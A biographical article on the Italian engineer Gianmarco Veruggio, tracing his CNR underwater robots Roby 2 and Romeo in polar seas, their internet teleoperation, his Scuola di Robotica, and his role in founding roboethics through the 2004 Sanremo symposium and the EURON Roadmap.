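# Gianmarco Veruggio: from underwater robots in Genoa to the founding of roboethics

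## Who is Gianmarco Veruggio, and how did he come to build robots?

Gianmarco Veruggio is an Italian engineer who built underwater robots for Italy's National Research Council (Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche, or CNR) in Genoa and took them to the Antarctic and the Arctic. Outside marine robotics, he is known for the word "roboethics". His biographies credit him with coining it in 2002 to name the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots.

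The outline of his career comes mostly from three short biographies: the abstract of *The Pransky interview* (2017), Joanne Pransky's question-and-answer piece in the journal *Industrial Robot*; the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page; and the Open Roboethics Institute's *Gianmarco Veruggio*. They share whole phrases, so they very probably derive from a single curriculum vitae, presumably his own, and should count as one source where they agree.

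### Railways first

Veruggio graduated in electronic engineering from the University of Genoa in 1980 and went to work in the Automation Division of Ansaldo, an Italian engineering company. Until 1983 he designed "fault-tolerant multiprocessor architectures for fail-safe control systems" there. According to Pransky, Veruggio was also on the team developing new automation for Italy's railway stations.

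If a computer with one processor decides which trains may enter a station, a wrong answer may give two trains permission to use the same stretch of track. Engineers can guard against this by running the calculation on three processors and using the majority answer. If each processor errs independently with probability *p*, at least two err together with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For a *p* of one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. The errors are not independent, however, if all three processors run a program that contains a mistake. A system that keeps working when a part fails is called fault-tolerant. A fail-safe system also needs a harmless state to enter when it can no longer operate, which on a railway usually means red signals and stationary trains. The biographies do not describe Ansaldo's designs, but majority voting is the standard example of fault tolerance.

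Both ideas appear years later in Romeo, the last underwater vehicle of Veruggio's Genoa laboratory. *Unmanned Marine Vehicles at CNR-ISSIA*, a 2008 conference paper by his former colleagues Caccia, Bibuli and others, reports that Romeo had eight thrusters, more than it strictly needed, which let it move much as before despite faults in the propulsion. When people steered Romeo over the internet, its control system set every target speed to zero if no command arrived within a fixed time, according to another colleague, Gabriele Bruzzone, in the Italian trade magazine *Automazione e Strumentazione* (2003). Neither account traces these features to Ansaldo, and both features are common practice in engineering, but a man with Veruggio's training would have found them familiar.

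### Robotlab and the CNR's institutes

In 1984 Veruggio joined the CNR's Institute of Naval Automation in Genoa (CNR-IAN) as a research scientist. He worked on control techniques, systems for collecting naval and marine data, and real-time computer graphics for simulation, which means drawing a simulated scene fast enough to keep up with events. Five years later he founded the institute's robotics department, known as Robotlab. The biographies give no reason for his turn to robots, but it is easy to understand. An underwater robot has to hold its course in moving water and send back measurements, and its pilot sees the sea only on a screen, so the new department could draw on all his earlier work at the institute.

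The simulation work found a use in Robotlab's Underwater Virtual World, which Bruzzone describes as a group of networked computers that imitated Romeo and its surroundings in real time. The robot's control software ran the same way whether connected to the real vehicle or the simulated one, so the engineers could test a new control algorithm or train a pilot without risking the vehicle or paying for a day at sea.

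The biographies summarize Veruggio's method as building working prototypes for use in a "virtual lab" environment. A 2002 CNR-Robotlab press release uses "virtual laboratory" to mean an arrangement in which marine scientists explore Arctic waters with a real robot from their own laboratories, rather than the simulator. During the Robotlab years he also served as a scientific officer on AMADEUS and ARAMIS, marine technology projects that the European Commission funded.

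Sources differ slightly on when he stopped running Robotlab. The three biographies give 2003, but Difesa Online, an Italian defence website that reviewed one of his books, lists him as director "up to 2002". Bruzzone still thanks him as the laboratory's head in the January 2003 issue of Automazione e Strumentazione. That favours 2003 but doesn't settle the date, because a January issue goes to press before January.

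All three biographies skip from 2003 to 2007, and Veruggio's post in between remains unknown. Marino (2004), in *La telerobotica si sveste... dell'infrastruttura*, an article for the January issue of another trade magazine, still places him at Robotlab. That May, Borrello (2004) called him the laboratory's founder in *Maybe, the ultimate robot !*. Neither article gives his job title. He kept working on marine robots, and the CNR's online repository holds his abstract *Marine Robotics and Society* (2005), so he had probably stayed on the council's staff.

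In 2007 he joined the CNR's institute for electronics, information engineering and telecommunications (CNR-IEIIT). Pransky says he went there to continue his research in robotics and to study its philosophical, social and ethical implications. The Lifeboat Foundation says he joined as a senior research scientist, while the Open Roboethics Institute says he joined as a research director. The first page mentions nothing later than 2007 and the second includes an honour from 2009, so the most likely explanation is that he was promoted after joining and the second page gives his later title for 2007. By 2017 he headed the institute's Genoa unit.

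The CNR renamed and merged some of its institutes in these years, but CNR-IEIIT is a separate body from Veruggio's old institute, CNR-IAN. CNR-IAN became the Genoa section of the Institute of Intelligent Systems for Automation (CNR-ISSIA), and Robotlab was working under that name by January 2003. Genoa's marine robotics now belongs to the CNR's Institute of Marine Engineering (CNR-INM), where Bruzzone has led the marine robotics group since 2015, according to Hydro International's *Gabriele Bruzzone*. The same profile lists him at CNR-INM since 1996, but it must be using the institute's present name for the earlier years, since he signed his 2003 article from CNR-ISSIA.

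The succession is easier to trace through the researchers than through the institutes' names. Five of the six researchers who wrote the 2008 paper on CNR-ISSIA's vehicles also co-wrote a 2023 paper on mapping an Antarctic bay. That paper is listed on CNR's page for a member of CNR-INM's Genoa branch, *GIACOPELLI, MAURO*. Simona Aracri, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, discussed the institute's field, robots that study the ocean, in April 2026 on Robohub's podcast *Robot Talk Episode 151* (2026). So the work that began with Robotlab continues at CNR-INM, which Veruggio did not join.

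He also stayed involved in marine robotics. CNR's list of his publications, *VERUGGIO, GIANMARCO*, includes eleven papers from 2010 to 2014 that he wrote with Bruzzone, Massimo Caccia and others in the field. They are about how an underwater vehicle can use camera or sonar images of the seabed to work out its own motion, or join them into a map. Later entries are about robots that care for elderly people, and the list ends in 2019.

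### What he meant by a robot

The word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for heavy or forced labour, and the writer Karel Čapek gave it its present meaning in a 1920 play. The preface to Fuschetto and Greco (2009), *Scienza e Coscienza delle Macchine*, an Italian collection with two chapters by Veruggio, explains the term by comparing two lawnmowers. An ordinary mower helps a person cut the grass and stands idle until someone starts and steers it, whereas a robot mower cuts the grass in the person's place. The difference is autonomy, which comes in degrees. A car does only what its driver makes it do, so it does not count as a robot. A "supervised" machine chooses among a few options within a tight program while a human operator watches, ready to stop it. More autonomous machines do a set job with no operator, and the most autonomous learn from their surroundings and make decisions.

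Veruggio's vehicles were remotely operated vehicles, or ROVs, which work under human supervision. Caccia and colleagues define an ROV as a vehicle attached to a cable that supplies power and carries data and video between the vehicle and its operators. An autonomous underwater vehicle, or AUV, has no cable. It carries its own power supply, navigation and control system, and usually communicates with its supervisors by sound. AUVs suit long surveys because the cable limits how far an ROV can go, but the cable also gives people on the surface a live picture, which matters for close work at the seabed.

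Romeo was an ROV with a pilot, but it can reasonably be called a robot because it could hold a heading, a depth or a distance from the bottom by itself. The pilot only had to choose the values.

Teleoperation is the control of a robot from a distance. Bruzzone lists nuclear power stations, the deep sea and space as places where it is needed. Delay is a persistent problem, because a pilot who sees the seabed as it was two seconds ago will correct a drift that has already changed, and may make it worse. Marino, who drew on conversations with Veruggio and Bruzzone, lists three requirements for operating a robot over the internet. The robot must be able to manage on its own when messages arrive late, some data must keep flowing so that its controllers always know where it is, and the operator needs "telepresence", a sense of the robot's surroundings convincing enough to act almost as if there.

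Marino also describes how designers of such robots divide the control system into three levels. The top level organises information and determines what the robot does. Its programs use symbolic reasoning, and their running time can't be predicted. The bottom level drives the motors and reads the instruments, which requires exact timing. Since these two levels cannot easily work together, a middle level plans, coordinates and translates between them. Caccia and colleagues report that the Genoa group built its own system from the bottom up, starting with the software for motors and sensors and then adding the levels that supervise and plan.

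Veruggio had set out his approach to design in a 109-page book, published in Rome by Di Renzo Editore in 1999. Gianlorenzo Capano's review on Difesa Online quotes several passages, but its English reads like a machine translation, so the quotations are more reliable for their sense than for their wording. According to Capano, the book reduces the robot to four parts: perception, a model of the world, evaluation and action. Veruggio was still using this scheme in 2004, when Marino named the same four parts as the pillars of a robot's intelligence, by which he meant its ability to work on its own.

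An underwater vehicle might be programmed to stay one metre above the seabed. In the perception step, its altimeter measures 80 centimetres. The vehicle compares this reading with what it expected from its model, which is a running estimate of where it is and what lies beneath it. If the reading does not fit, perhaps because a fish has just swum under the altimeter, a well-designed robot gives it little weight. Without the model, the robot would react to every reading, including the wrong ones. If the reading fits, the robot updates the model. In the evaluation step, it finds that it is 20 centimetres too low and chooses a gentle climb. In the action step, it fires its vertical thrusters, and then the altimeter takes another reading.

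The book then applies the scheme to underwater robots, which must keep their electronics dry, withstand very high pressure and have the right buoyancy. Veruggio says he took a marine animal as his reference, not a diver, because animals have developed in the sea for millions of years, while a human under water is trying to readjust to a place that is no longer home. He cannot have meant the animal's shape, since Romeo was an open steel frame, 130 centimetres long and 90 wide, with titanium cylinders bolted into it. He seems to mean that the designer starts with what a body needs in the sea, rather than with a human body and the equipment that keeps it alive there. Scuola di Robotica, the association he founded in 2000 to teach and explain robotics, argues similarly in an undated text that humans came from the sea but have adapted too much to land to return to the depths in person, so they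 must build robots to work there for them.

The book's other theme is usefulness. Veruggio writes that designers should study machines that solve real problems, rather than toys that only please their makers or fill specialist journals. He says users must also make an effort to adapt to new ways of working, just as they must learn to balance before a bicycle can take them farther with less effort.

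Many engineers say this kind of thing, and Romeo's design supports it to some extent. Marine scientists wanted pictures and samples from close to the seabed without disturbing it, so the builders put the vertical propellers at the top of the frame, as far from the mud as they could. Caccia and colleagues write that the size of the boat at the Italian Antarctic station, about 16 metres long, and its crew of two or three people limited the vehicle's size and held its weight to 500 kilograms.

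## What did his underwater robots do in the polar seas?

Between 1993 and 2002 Robotlab took two underwater robots, Roby 2 and its successor Romeo, to the polar seas. Both dived at Terra Nova Bay in the Ross Sea, where Italy has its Antarctic station, and Romeo later worked in a fjord in Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Romeo filmed the seabed, caught plankton under the ice and carried other people's instruments. On its last two trips of that period, people steered it from far away over the internet.

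### From Roby to Romeo

Robotlab had been building vehicles since 1990. In his Difesa Online review of the 1999 book, Capano names four: "Philip 17" (which looks like a translated nickname), Roby, Roby 2 and Romeo. He does not describe the first two. Roby 2 went to Antarctica in the 1993-94 summer season and Romeo in 1997-98. *Polar marine robotics*, a later set of CNR slides by Caccia, Odetti and Beroldo, shows the crew lowering the vehicle through a tent-covered hole in the pack ice.

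Pransky credits Veruggio with leading the Antarctic robotics campaigns of 1993, 1997 and 2001, each part of a larger Italian expedition, and the Arctic campaign of 2002. Several colleagues shared the work. *ROBY goes to Antarctica* (Bono, Bruzzone and colleagues, 1994), which describes the first campaign, has six authors, including Massimo Caccia, Edoardo Spirandelli and, listed last, Veruggio. For Romeo's internet trials, Gabriele Bruzzone thanks Veruggio as head of the laboratory and credits the design and fieldwork to Riccardo Bono, Giorgio Bruzzone, Caccia, Paolo Coletta and Spirandelli. For the Arctic campaign, Comune di Imperia and CNR-Robotlab (2002) named Veruggio head of the project and Bono head of the expedition.

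According to Capano, Roby 2 made 15 dives in 100 days, while Romeo completed 75 missions in 134 days, nearly four times the rate. But these figures come from Veruggio's own book, and Capano does not explain whether a "mission" is the same as a "dive", or whether the days include those lost to weather. Caccia and colleagues' 2008 paper on the Genoa vehicles describes Romeo's missions but does not count them. The team had also learned from its first season, so its experience may explain the higher rate as much as the new robot does.

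### Why Romeo looked the way it did

The group designed Romeo in the mid-1990s, when builders of research ROVs were debating how to make them modular, so that a scientist could change one part without redesigning the rest. Caccia and colleagues place Romeo in the same generation as Victor, from the French marine institute IFREMER, and Tiburon, from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California. All three had networked electronics and an exchangeable sled for instruments, but Victor and Tiburon were built for deep water, while Romeo could go no deeper than 500 metres.

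The small boat and crew at Terra Nova Bay limited Romeo's depth as well as its weight. At 500 metres, the water pressure is about 50 atmospheres, which puts a load of some 40 tonnes on each end of Romeo's largest cylinder, 32 centimetres across. A deeper-diving robot needs thicker walls and a longer cable, and the added weight would soon make it hard for such a small crew to handle.

Romeo had four horizontal thrusters at the corners of its frame and four vertical ones at the top. The horizontal thrusters moved it forward and sideways and changed its heading. The vertical ones controlled its depth and its tilt, both front to back and side to side. Each group controlled three kinds of movement, so three thrusters would have been enough in principle, and the fourth was a spare that was always running. This arrangement let a pilot hold Romeo still just above the mud, as biologists need for camera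 work.

The robot carried instruments on the toolsled, a tray 30 centimetres deep that the crew fixed under the main frame. The sled needed only two connectors, one for power and one for data, so a research group could build its equipment into a sled without modifying the robot. For a European project in the Mediterranean, the sled carried probes that measured temperature, acidity, sulphide and oxygen in the sediment, and the pilot placed them directly over hot vents.

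A 600-metre fibre-optic cable connected Romeo to the surface and carried 10 megabits of data a second, along with video. At its full depth of 500 metres, the robot could move about 330 metres horizontally from the boat if the cable was perfectly straight, and less with any slack.

The control system ran on three linked networks. In the network inside the robot, a computer handled navigation and the motors. The surface network connected the consoles of the pilot, the supervisor and the marine scientist to a computer that gathered their commands and resolved any conflicts. The third network, in the laboratory, ran the simulator, the Underwater Virtual World. Since each console was just a computer sending messages, the design did not require it to be on the boat.

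### Under the ice

In Romeo's first Antarctic season, the team used it to sample zooplankton, the small drifting animals that many fish eat. They fitted a net sampler to the sled and drove it beneath the pack ice, where a ship cannot tow a net. Over several expeditions, Romeo also filmed and photographed the seabed of a specially protected area near the station. In 2001-02 it carried a laser fluorosensor for the Italian research agency ENEA. This instrument detects substances in the water by the light they give off when the laser beam hits them.

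The most elaborate job came in 2003-04, around the end of Veruggio's time as head of the laboratory. Romeo placed a glass box, 30 centimetres square and 20 high, on the seabed under the ice and retrieved it 24 hours later. The box enclosed a small patch of seabed and the water above it, so that instruments could track changes such as the fall in oxygen as the animals inside used it up. To save power, a timer turned the equipment on for five minutes every half hour, giving about four hours of measurements and video in a day. The acoustic positioning system, with its transducer in a hole in the ice, could guide the robot to within a few metres of the box, close enough for the pilot to see it. The following season, the robot surveyed the seabed and the breeding behaviour of fish in nearby Tethys Bay.

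Caccia and colleagues write as engineers and list what Romeo carried and collected. Their list is good evidence that the vehicle was a working tool for other scientists, which was the standard Veruggio had set in his book. They don't report what the biologists learned from it, so their paper can't be used to judge how much Romeo contributed to polar biology.

### Steering Romeo from far away

In 1999, Bruzzone, Bono and colleagues (1999) began the internet work by connecting Romeo to a mission controller in Lisbon, a program that decides which task a robot should do next. Portuguese researchers at the Instituto Superior Técnico had developed the program for a different vehicle. It ran Romeo's missions first in the simulator and then in a swimming pool in Genoa.

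In *Nel 2014 l'uomo metterà piede su Marte*, a 2002 science page in l'Unità that included a report on Romeo, Veruggio pointed out that part of the intelligence controlling the robot had been in Lisbon. He imagined many robots, each with a standard set of basic abilities, downloading whatever further artificial intelligence a job required. The pool test was a simple mission with one robot and one remote program, so it supports little more than the first step of that idea.

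E-Robot1 took the method to Antarctica between December 2001 and January 2002. Romeo dived at Terra Nova Bay with its control station on the pack ice. The aim was to show that anybody with an ordinary internet connection could drive the robot. E-Robot2, in September 2002, had the more practical aim of letting marine scientists use the robot for their own observations without leaving their laboratories. They worked at the Scottish Association for Marine Science near Oban, the University of Tromsø in Norway and two CNR institutes in Naples, while Romeo dived in the Kongsfjord, at 79 degrees north, near the CNR's base at Ny-Ålesund.

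Gabriele Bruzzone's article in Automazione e Strumentazione describes how users controlled Romeo through a web browser. Suppose a biologist in Oban notices something at the edge of the picture and wants Romeo to turn 20 degrees to the right. Her browser has already downloaded a small Java program that shows the view from the pilot's camera, surrounded by dials for speed, heading, depth and the thrust of the eight motors. She enters a new heading, and the program sends it to a computer at Robotlab in Genoa, which checks that she is the current pilot.

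The command goes from Genoa to a router at the CNR's network service in Rome, then over four digital telephone lines to Ny-Ålesund. A radio link using an early version of Wi-Fi carries it from the station to a second computer on the support boat. That computer passes it to Romeo's control system, which sends it down the cable. The robot compares the new heading with its compass reading and runs the thrusters until the two match. Pictures and readings return by the same route.

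The four telephone lines had the least capacity of any part of this route. Each carried 64 kilobits a second, 256 in all, while the radio link could carry 11,000. Half of the 256 went to a videoconference between the scientists and the crew on the fjord. That left 128 kilobits, or 16 kilobytes, a second for the commands, readings and images. A compressed picture of 10 kilobytes would take more than half a second to send even if nothing else were using the line. Bruzzone gives neither the frame rate nor the delay, but the images the biologist steered by must have been more like a series of stills than film.

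She could do so because she only set targets. Romeo itself made the rapid corrections needed to stay on target, so the delay on the line did not affect them.

Only one person at a time could pilot the robot. Everyone else could connect as an observer and see the same pictures and dials, though the Genoa computer limited visitors to a fixed number because too many would have overloaded the channel. Bruzzone does not explain why there was only one pilot, but two people setting different headings would have made the robot swing between them.

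The engineers also had to plan for a broken connection. Without the automatic reset of target speeds to zero, a one-minute failure while Romeo was moving forward at 30 centimetres a second would have let it travel another 18 metres towards any obstacle ahead, pulling its cable behind it.

The weather disrupted the work more than the telephone lines did. The team had planned to put Romeo in the water from 1 to 15 September, but strong winds and a faulty gyrocompass delayed it, and Bruzzone reports two days of use at sea, 17 and 18 September. On those days the scientists steered Romeo along the bottom of the fjord, observed the animals and plants there, collected data and took photographs, which went straight onto a public web page.

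Bruzzone expects such systems to cut costs, with technicians at sea looking after the robot while specialists take turns from their offices. E-Robot2 saved the biologists a trip to Svalbard, but the engineers still had to go, and they waited more than two weeks for two days of diving.

### How much of this was new?

Veruggio's group and his biographers make several different claims that his work was the first of its kind. In its announcement of E-Robot2, CNR-Robotlab called E-Robot1 the first experiment in internet robotics by satellite in Antarctica. Pransky's biography repeats this claim, which is wrong as worded.

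NASA had piloted a robot remotely under the Antarctic sea ice eight years before Romeo. Stoker (1994), in *Field Experiments using Telepresence and Virtual Reality to Control Remote Vehicles*, describes an ROV that NASA's Ames Research Center deployed there in 1993 as practice for exploring Mars. For more than two months, pilots drove it both from the hole in the ice and from a control room in California. The remote pilots worked by satellite over a "bidirectional Internet link", with live stereo video and a computer-drawn model of the seabed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Oceans* (1999) also mentions the vehicle and its pilot in the San Francisco Bay Area. Robotlab's veterans acknowledge the precedent in the CNR slides, which list NASA's experiment before Romeo's.

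In *Internet-based tele-operation of an ROV in Antarctica* (2003), Caccia, Bruzzone and colleagues, including Veruggio, made a narrower claim. They wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first satellite-operated ROV that people browsing the web could use directly. NASA's experiment doesn't contradict this, because its remote pilots sat in a NASA control room, and neither do the earlier web robots. Marino places Romeo in a line that began with the robot arm Ken Goldberg put on the web in California in 1994, but that arm was on dry land. The narrower claim therefore stands on the available evidence, though it is limited to what the team knew.

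Outsiders had driven an underwater robot by satellite even earlier. Yoerger, Weiman and Somers (1991) report in *Remote control of a telerobotic underwater vehicle via satellite* that students at sites across North America piloted one during an archaeological expedition in Lake Ontario. The expedition was part of the JASON Project, an educational programme of the oceanographer Robert Ballard. The Los Angeles Times' *Sunken Ships Become TV Stars* describes a ten-year-old in Memphis steering the robot with a joystick. Romeo's real advance was that its users needed only a browser, whereas those students had to go to a place with a satellite link and a control station.

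Pransky calls E-Robot2 the first Arctic experiment in "worldwide internet robotics". No earlier case has been found, but this is not surprising for such a narrow category. Robots had worked under Arctic ice since 1972, when the University of Washington sent an untethered vehicle beneath a drifting ice island. In its announcement, Robotlab more modestly called E-Robot2 Italy's first marine robotics campaign in the Arctic.

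### Live science for schools

Veruggio wanted schoolchildren to see the robots at work, and his association Scuola di Robotica organised "live science" sessions around the expeditions. The best-documented session took place on 11 September 2002. According to the press release *In videoconferenza con Romeo* (2002), hundreds of students at about twenty sites in Italy, fifteen of them schools, talked for almost two hours with Veruggio and his team in Ny-Ålesund. A Salesian school near Milan directed the broadcast. The students watched Romeo live on the seabed, and some drove it from an ordinary PC.

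This is hard to reconcile with Bruzzone's account, in which Romeo worked at sea only on 17 and 18 September. The release, dated 13 September, also describes the marine scientists' piloting as already done. Bruzzone may have left out a short dive close to shore, but more likely somebody wrote part of the release beforehand, from the plan. The videoconference clearly took place, but the claim that students drove the robot that day needs better evidence.

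Another public session followed on 5 February 2003 at the Genoa aquarium, with Veruggio in the hall and Bono on a satellite link from Terra Nova Bay. The programme, *Antartide in diretta*, by the Acquario di Genova, Museo Nazionale dell'Antartide and CNR-Robotlab, credited Romeo with a "singular record" for working in both polar regions in one year, 2002. The dates fit this claim only because E-Robot1 ran into January 2002. The organisers also promised an E-Robot3, with Romeo back online from Antarctica in the 2003-04 season. Caccia and colleagues list no such experiment among Romeo's internet trials, and their entry for that season is the glass box under the ice.

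## How did a marine engineer come to propose an ethics of robotics?

Veruggio took up the ethics of robotics through Scuola di Robotica, the Genoa association that organised the live sessions with Romeo for schools. In January 2004 the association brought robot builders to Sanremo to meet philosophers, lawyers and theologians. Veruggio named their subject "roboethics", a word he says he had coined in 2002. In 2006 he coordinated a first guide to the field's problems, with European funding.

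### A school without classrooms

Scuola di Robotica (2017) credits a group of roboticists and humanities scholars with founding the association. One of them, Fiorella Operto, told the Italian web magazine Dols that she and Veruggio founded it together. She said it became official in 2000 but had already been training teachers for two years.

Scuola di Robotica works in existing schools, with pupils and their teachers, and also addresses the general public. In a text for its project partners, it describes itself as "not a traditional school, with walls, classrooms and benches".

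Much of the teaching uses small robot kits. In one exercise, pupils program a wheeled robot to follow a line. If a wheel slips or the light changes, a program that worked a minute ago can send the robot off course. Operto told Dols that many teachers value this uncertainty, which pupils do not encounter in textbook problems.

Robot@Scuola, which the association started with the Italian research ministry in 2005, involved more than a hundred schools in 15 regions. Another project, Roberta, taught girls as young as seven or eight to build robots from Lego bricks, electric motors and control software. After three years, Operto admitted that it was too early to know whether the project would produce scientists. In an interview with Correale Santacroce, she described a national agreement on educational robotics that the association entered in March 2011 with the CNR, several universities and companies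 such as Comau and Intel's Italian branch. A more recent Scuola di Robotica project, *Future Orienteering*, gives pupils 100 hours in a school year to study a problem, often a local one, and devise a solution.

Veruggio was president at the time of the Sanremo meeting. Operto had succeeded him by about 2011, when Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Accordo di rete nazionale* listed her as president. Emanuele Micheli held the post by September 2025, according to Dicolab (2025). In the Dicolab programme, the association helps museums, archives and libraries with digital work. It also still teaches children. MEET's *Robotics Summer Camps 2026* (2026) advertised weekly camps for ages 7 to 12 under the association's direction.

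### Fiorella Operto

Operto (1949-2026) studied philosophy and came to robotics from publishing. After working for an American publisher, she helped start "I Dialoghi", a series of popular science books at Di Renzo Editore (Fondazione Bassetti, 2008). In those years she interviewed scientists such as the chemist Max Perutz and the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. From 1998 to 2004 she worked with the CNR's robotics department to explain its research to the public. Di Renzo also published Veruggio's 1999 book, so they may have met through the publisher, though neither says so.

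Operto credited Veruggio with roboethics. A short CV, Citemos' *Fiorella Operto* (2017), says that she worked with him to promote the idea in 2004. Her own contribution is clearer in Veruggio and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, a joint interview from about five years after Sanremo. He does most of the talking about robots, while she brings in history and philosophy. For example, she suspects that some engineers have an inferiority complex about their work. Drawing on the historian Paolo Rossi, she traces it to ancient Greece, where free citizens despised the mechanical arts. She does not say what this means for ethics, but an engineer who regards his work as mere technique is unlikely to think he owes society an account of it.

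Operto also insisted that roboethics "was not born without parents". Computer ethics and bioethics had already examined many of its problems, including technological addiction, unequal access and responsibility for what an autonomous system does. She therefore wanted the new field to take its principles from those two. Her account is more modest than the association's statement that its symposium started the field.

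euRobotics, the European robotics association, remembers Fiorella Operto mainly as an educator. Its June 2026 obituary, *Fiorella Operto (1949-2026)*, praises her many years as Italy's coordinator for European Robotics Week. It also quotes her colleague Filippo Bogliolo, who recalled that she talked to Nobel laureates and homeless people, and that the Pope answered when she wrote to him.

### Acting before the damage

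A year after Sanremo, Veruggio (2005) set out his reasons in *The Birth of Roboethics*, a short paper for a workshop in Barcelona. He argued that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", after which a shocked public in many countries had demanded a halt or strict controls. Robotics was growing fast, and people were already asking whether robots could do good or evil, or endanger humankind. He therefore thought roboticists should take up these questions before a disaster forced them to.

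Some of the alarm came from scientists. Veruggio cites Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who warned against thinking machines that could copy themselves, and Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, whose 2000 article in *Wired* listed robotics among the technologies that might endanger the human species. By contrast, the American writer J. Storrs Hall argued that people had a duty to build machines morally better than themselves, if they could. Veruggio found such questions reasonable but sometimes overdramatic. He preferred to point to what robots already did, such as helping scientists and, as "intelligent" weapons, killing people.

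His argument is also practical, because a public that can stop research threatens the researchers. He was more open about this in the later interview with Operto, saying that the robotics community must become "the author of its own destiny", with help from philosophers and lawyers.

The comparison with genetic engineering is weaker than he suggests. Molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California the following year, before any known accident. But Asilomar supports his main point, because it shows that scientists can act early.

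Veruggio's association spent a lot of time explaining robots to schoolchildren. This work was probably part of the background to roboethics, but there is little evidence that it, or the children's questions, led him to ethics. The 2005 paper doesn't mention the schools. The closest evidence is a later interview, in which Veruggio says a side mission of roboethics is to free robotics from the "magical conception" that films and novels have spread. He compares this to the work of 18th-century scientists who took the magic out of electricity and magnetism. His account fits what the association was doing, but he gave it years after the event, and it describes the purpose of roboethics rather than its origin.

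### The idea and the word

Others were discussing the idea before Veruggio. In 2001 José María Galván, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, spoke about "technoethics", the ethical dimension of technology, at a workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. He had been working with Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Dario's reasoning explains why robots in particular needed attention. He said engineers used to build industrial robots for trained specialists but now had to design robots that could cooperate with people, a very different job.

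Veruggio reports all this himself. The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), the guide that came out of the later European project, begins its "pre-history" of the subject with the Waseda workshop, followed by Galván's contribution to a 2002 engineering conference. The philosopher Mario Bunge had already used the word "technoethics" in the 1970s.

The word "roboethics" is harder to date. The 2005 paper does not say when Veruggio coined it. The year 2002 appears in two texts from 2006, the guide and Veruggio's conference paper *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, but in both cases the date rests on his own account. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, give no year for the coinage and say only that the name was "officially proposed" at the Sanremo symposium. Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, likewise dates its first official use to 2004. In the joint interview, he said that the word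 "did not exist before" and could not be found on Google.

Other scholars do not settle whether Veruggio coined "roboethics". According to *The Rise of the Robotethicist*, he "seems to have coined" the word in 2002 at a workshop connected with a conference of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. But his own list of early events mentions only Galván's "Techno-Ethics" at that year's conference. *The Quest for Roboethics* credits him without qualification, but cites one of his own publications from 2006. Ishihara notes that S. Tachi referred to "robot ethics" in a 2002 publication, so the two-word phrase was already in use in the year Veruggio gives for his coinage.

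Italy's president and its education minister both called the meeting "Etica e Robotica" (ethics and robotics) in their messages to Sanremo. Perhaps the organisers had approached them under this plainer title, which would be a small sign that the word "roboethics" was still unfamiliar in early 2004. No printed use of the word by Veruggio or anyone else has turned up from before the symposium. That does not prove much, because a leaflet or web page from 2002 could easily have disappeared. Veruggio very probably invented the word, but the 2002 date depends on his own account.

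### Two days in Sanremo

The First International Symposium on Roboethics took place on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel, where Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, spent his last years. Galván and Dario helped to organise it. Scuola di Robotica's closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists Dario's laboratory and Galván's theological institute as the association's partners. Galván and Veruggio had both spoken at the press conference in the Italian Senate that announced the symposium.

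Hirochika Inoue, one of the "fathers" of Japan's humanoid robots, led the Japanese delegation, and Ronald Arkin came from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Two other guests held positions from which they could take the subject further. Kazuo Tanie was president of the IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, and Henrik Christensen coordinated EURON, the European Robotics Research Network. The second day included talks on robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and elderly people. Students from local schools helped translate when journalists interviewed the speakers.

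The closing report describes the press office, the poster and the gala dinner, but little of what the speakers argued. The best source on the debate is an analysis by the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, which Veruggio summarised in 2005. She identified three attitudes. Some people considered their work strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Some were concerned with short-term good and bad, such as whether robots would respect social conventions or help the elderly. Others thought about long-term effects, such as the gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones.

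The 2005 summary warns that the short-term judgements of good and bad rest on the present values of industrialised countries. The 2006 guide drops this warning and attributes the three attitudes to "the robotics community". Operto did the same in an interview with Hankins (2008). Cerqui had described the debate at a single meeting on ethics, which presumably attracted few people with no interest in the subject. None of these texts gives the number of people who held each view. Her scheme is useful for sorting opinions, but it can't show how common they were among roboticists.

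The symposium ended with a round table. Afterwards, Tanie suggested that his society set up a committee on the subject, and Christensen suggested a workshop.

### The committee and the Atelier

Tanie's society set up a Technical Committee on Roboethics within the year. Its first members were Dario, Arkin and Tanie; Veruggio was not one of them. Their task was to promote discussion between researchers, philosophers and ethicists and help them develop shared ways of handling ethical problems. The committee organised the Barcelona workshop of April 2005 at which Veruggio presented his paper.

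He later chaired the committee, according to the author note in *Model behaviour*, his article for the British magazine *The Engineer*. He probably shared the post, because the 2006 guide refers to the committee's "Chairs" in the plural.

Christensen's suggestion very probably led to the EURON Roboethics Atelier, or workshop. Scuola di Robotica proposed it together with the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna and LAAS, a French public research laboratory, and EURON agreed in 2005 to pay for it. The Barcelona paper announced the Atelier for October 2005 in Rome. Veruggio's *La nascita della Roboetica*, an Italian version of the same text, gave the date as 2006, still in Rome. The Atelier met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. None of these documents explains the changes.

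The organisers chose participants who had taken part in earlier events on the ethics of technology or robotics, had a "cross-cultural attitude" and were interested in applied ethics. They asked each for a major contribution in their own field and shorter ones on other topics, even outside it. These criteria were sensible for a working group, but they gave engineers who thought ethics was none of their business, one of Cerqui's three groups, little chance to object to the result.

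### What the Roadmap covers

The result was the *Roboethics Roadmap*. Release 1.1, from July 2006, is 42 pages long and marked "restricted circulation". According to Veruggio, more than 50 people from the sciences and the humanities contributed. Some passages are credited to individuals, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argued that a machine can be a moral agent, able to do good or evil, without having a mind. Other contributors saw robots as mere machines. The *Roadmap* lists these positions without endorsing any of them.

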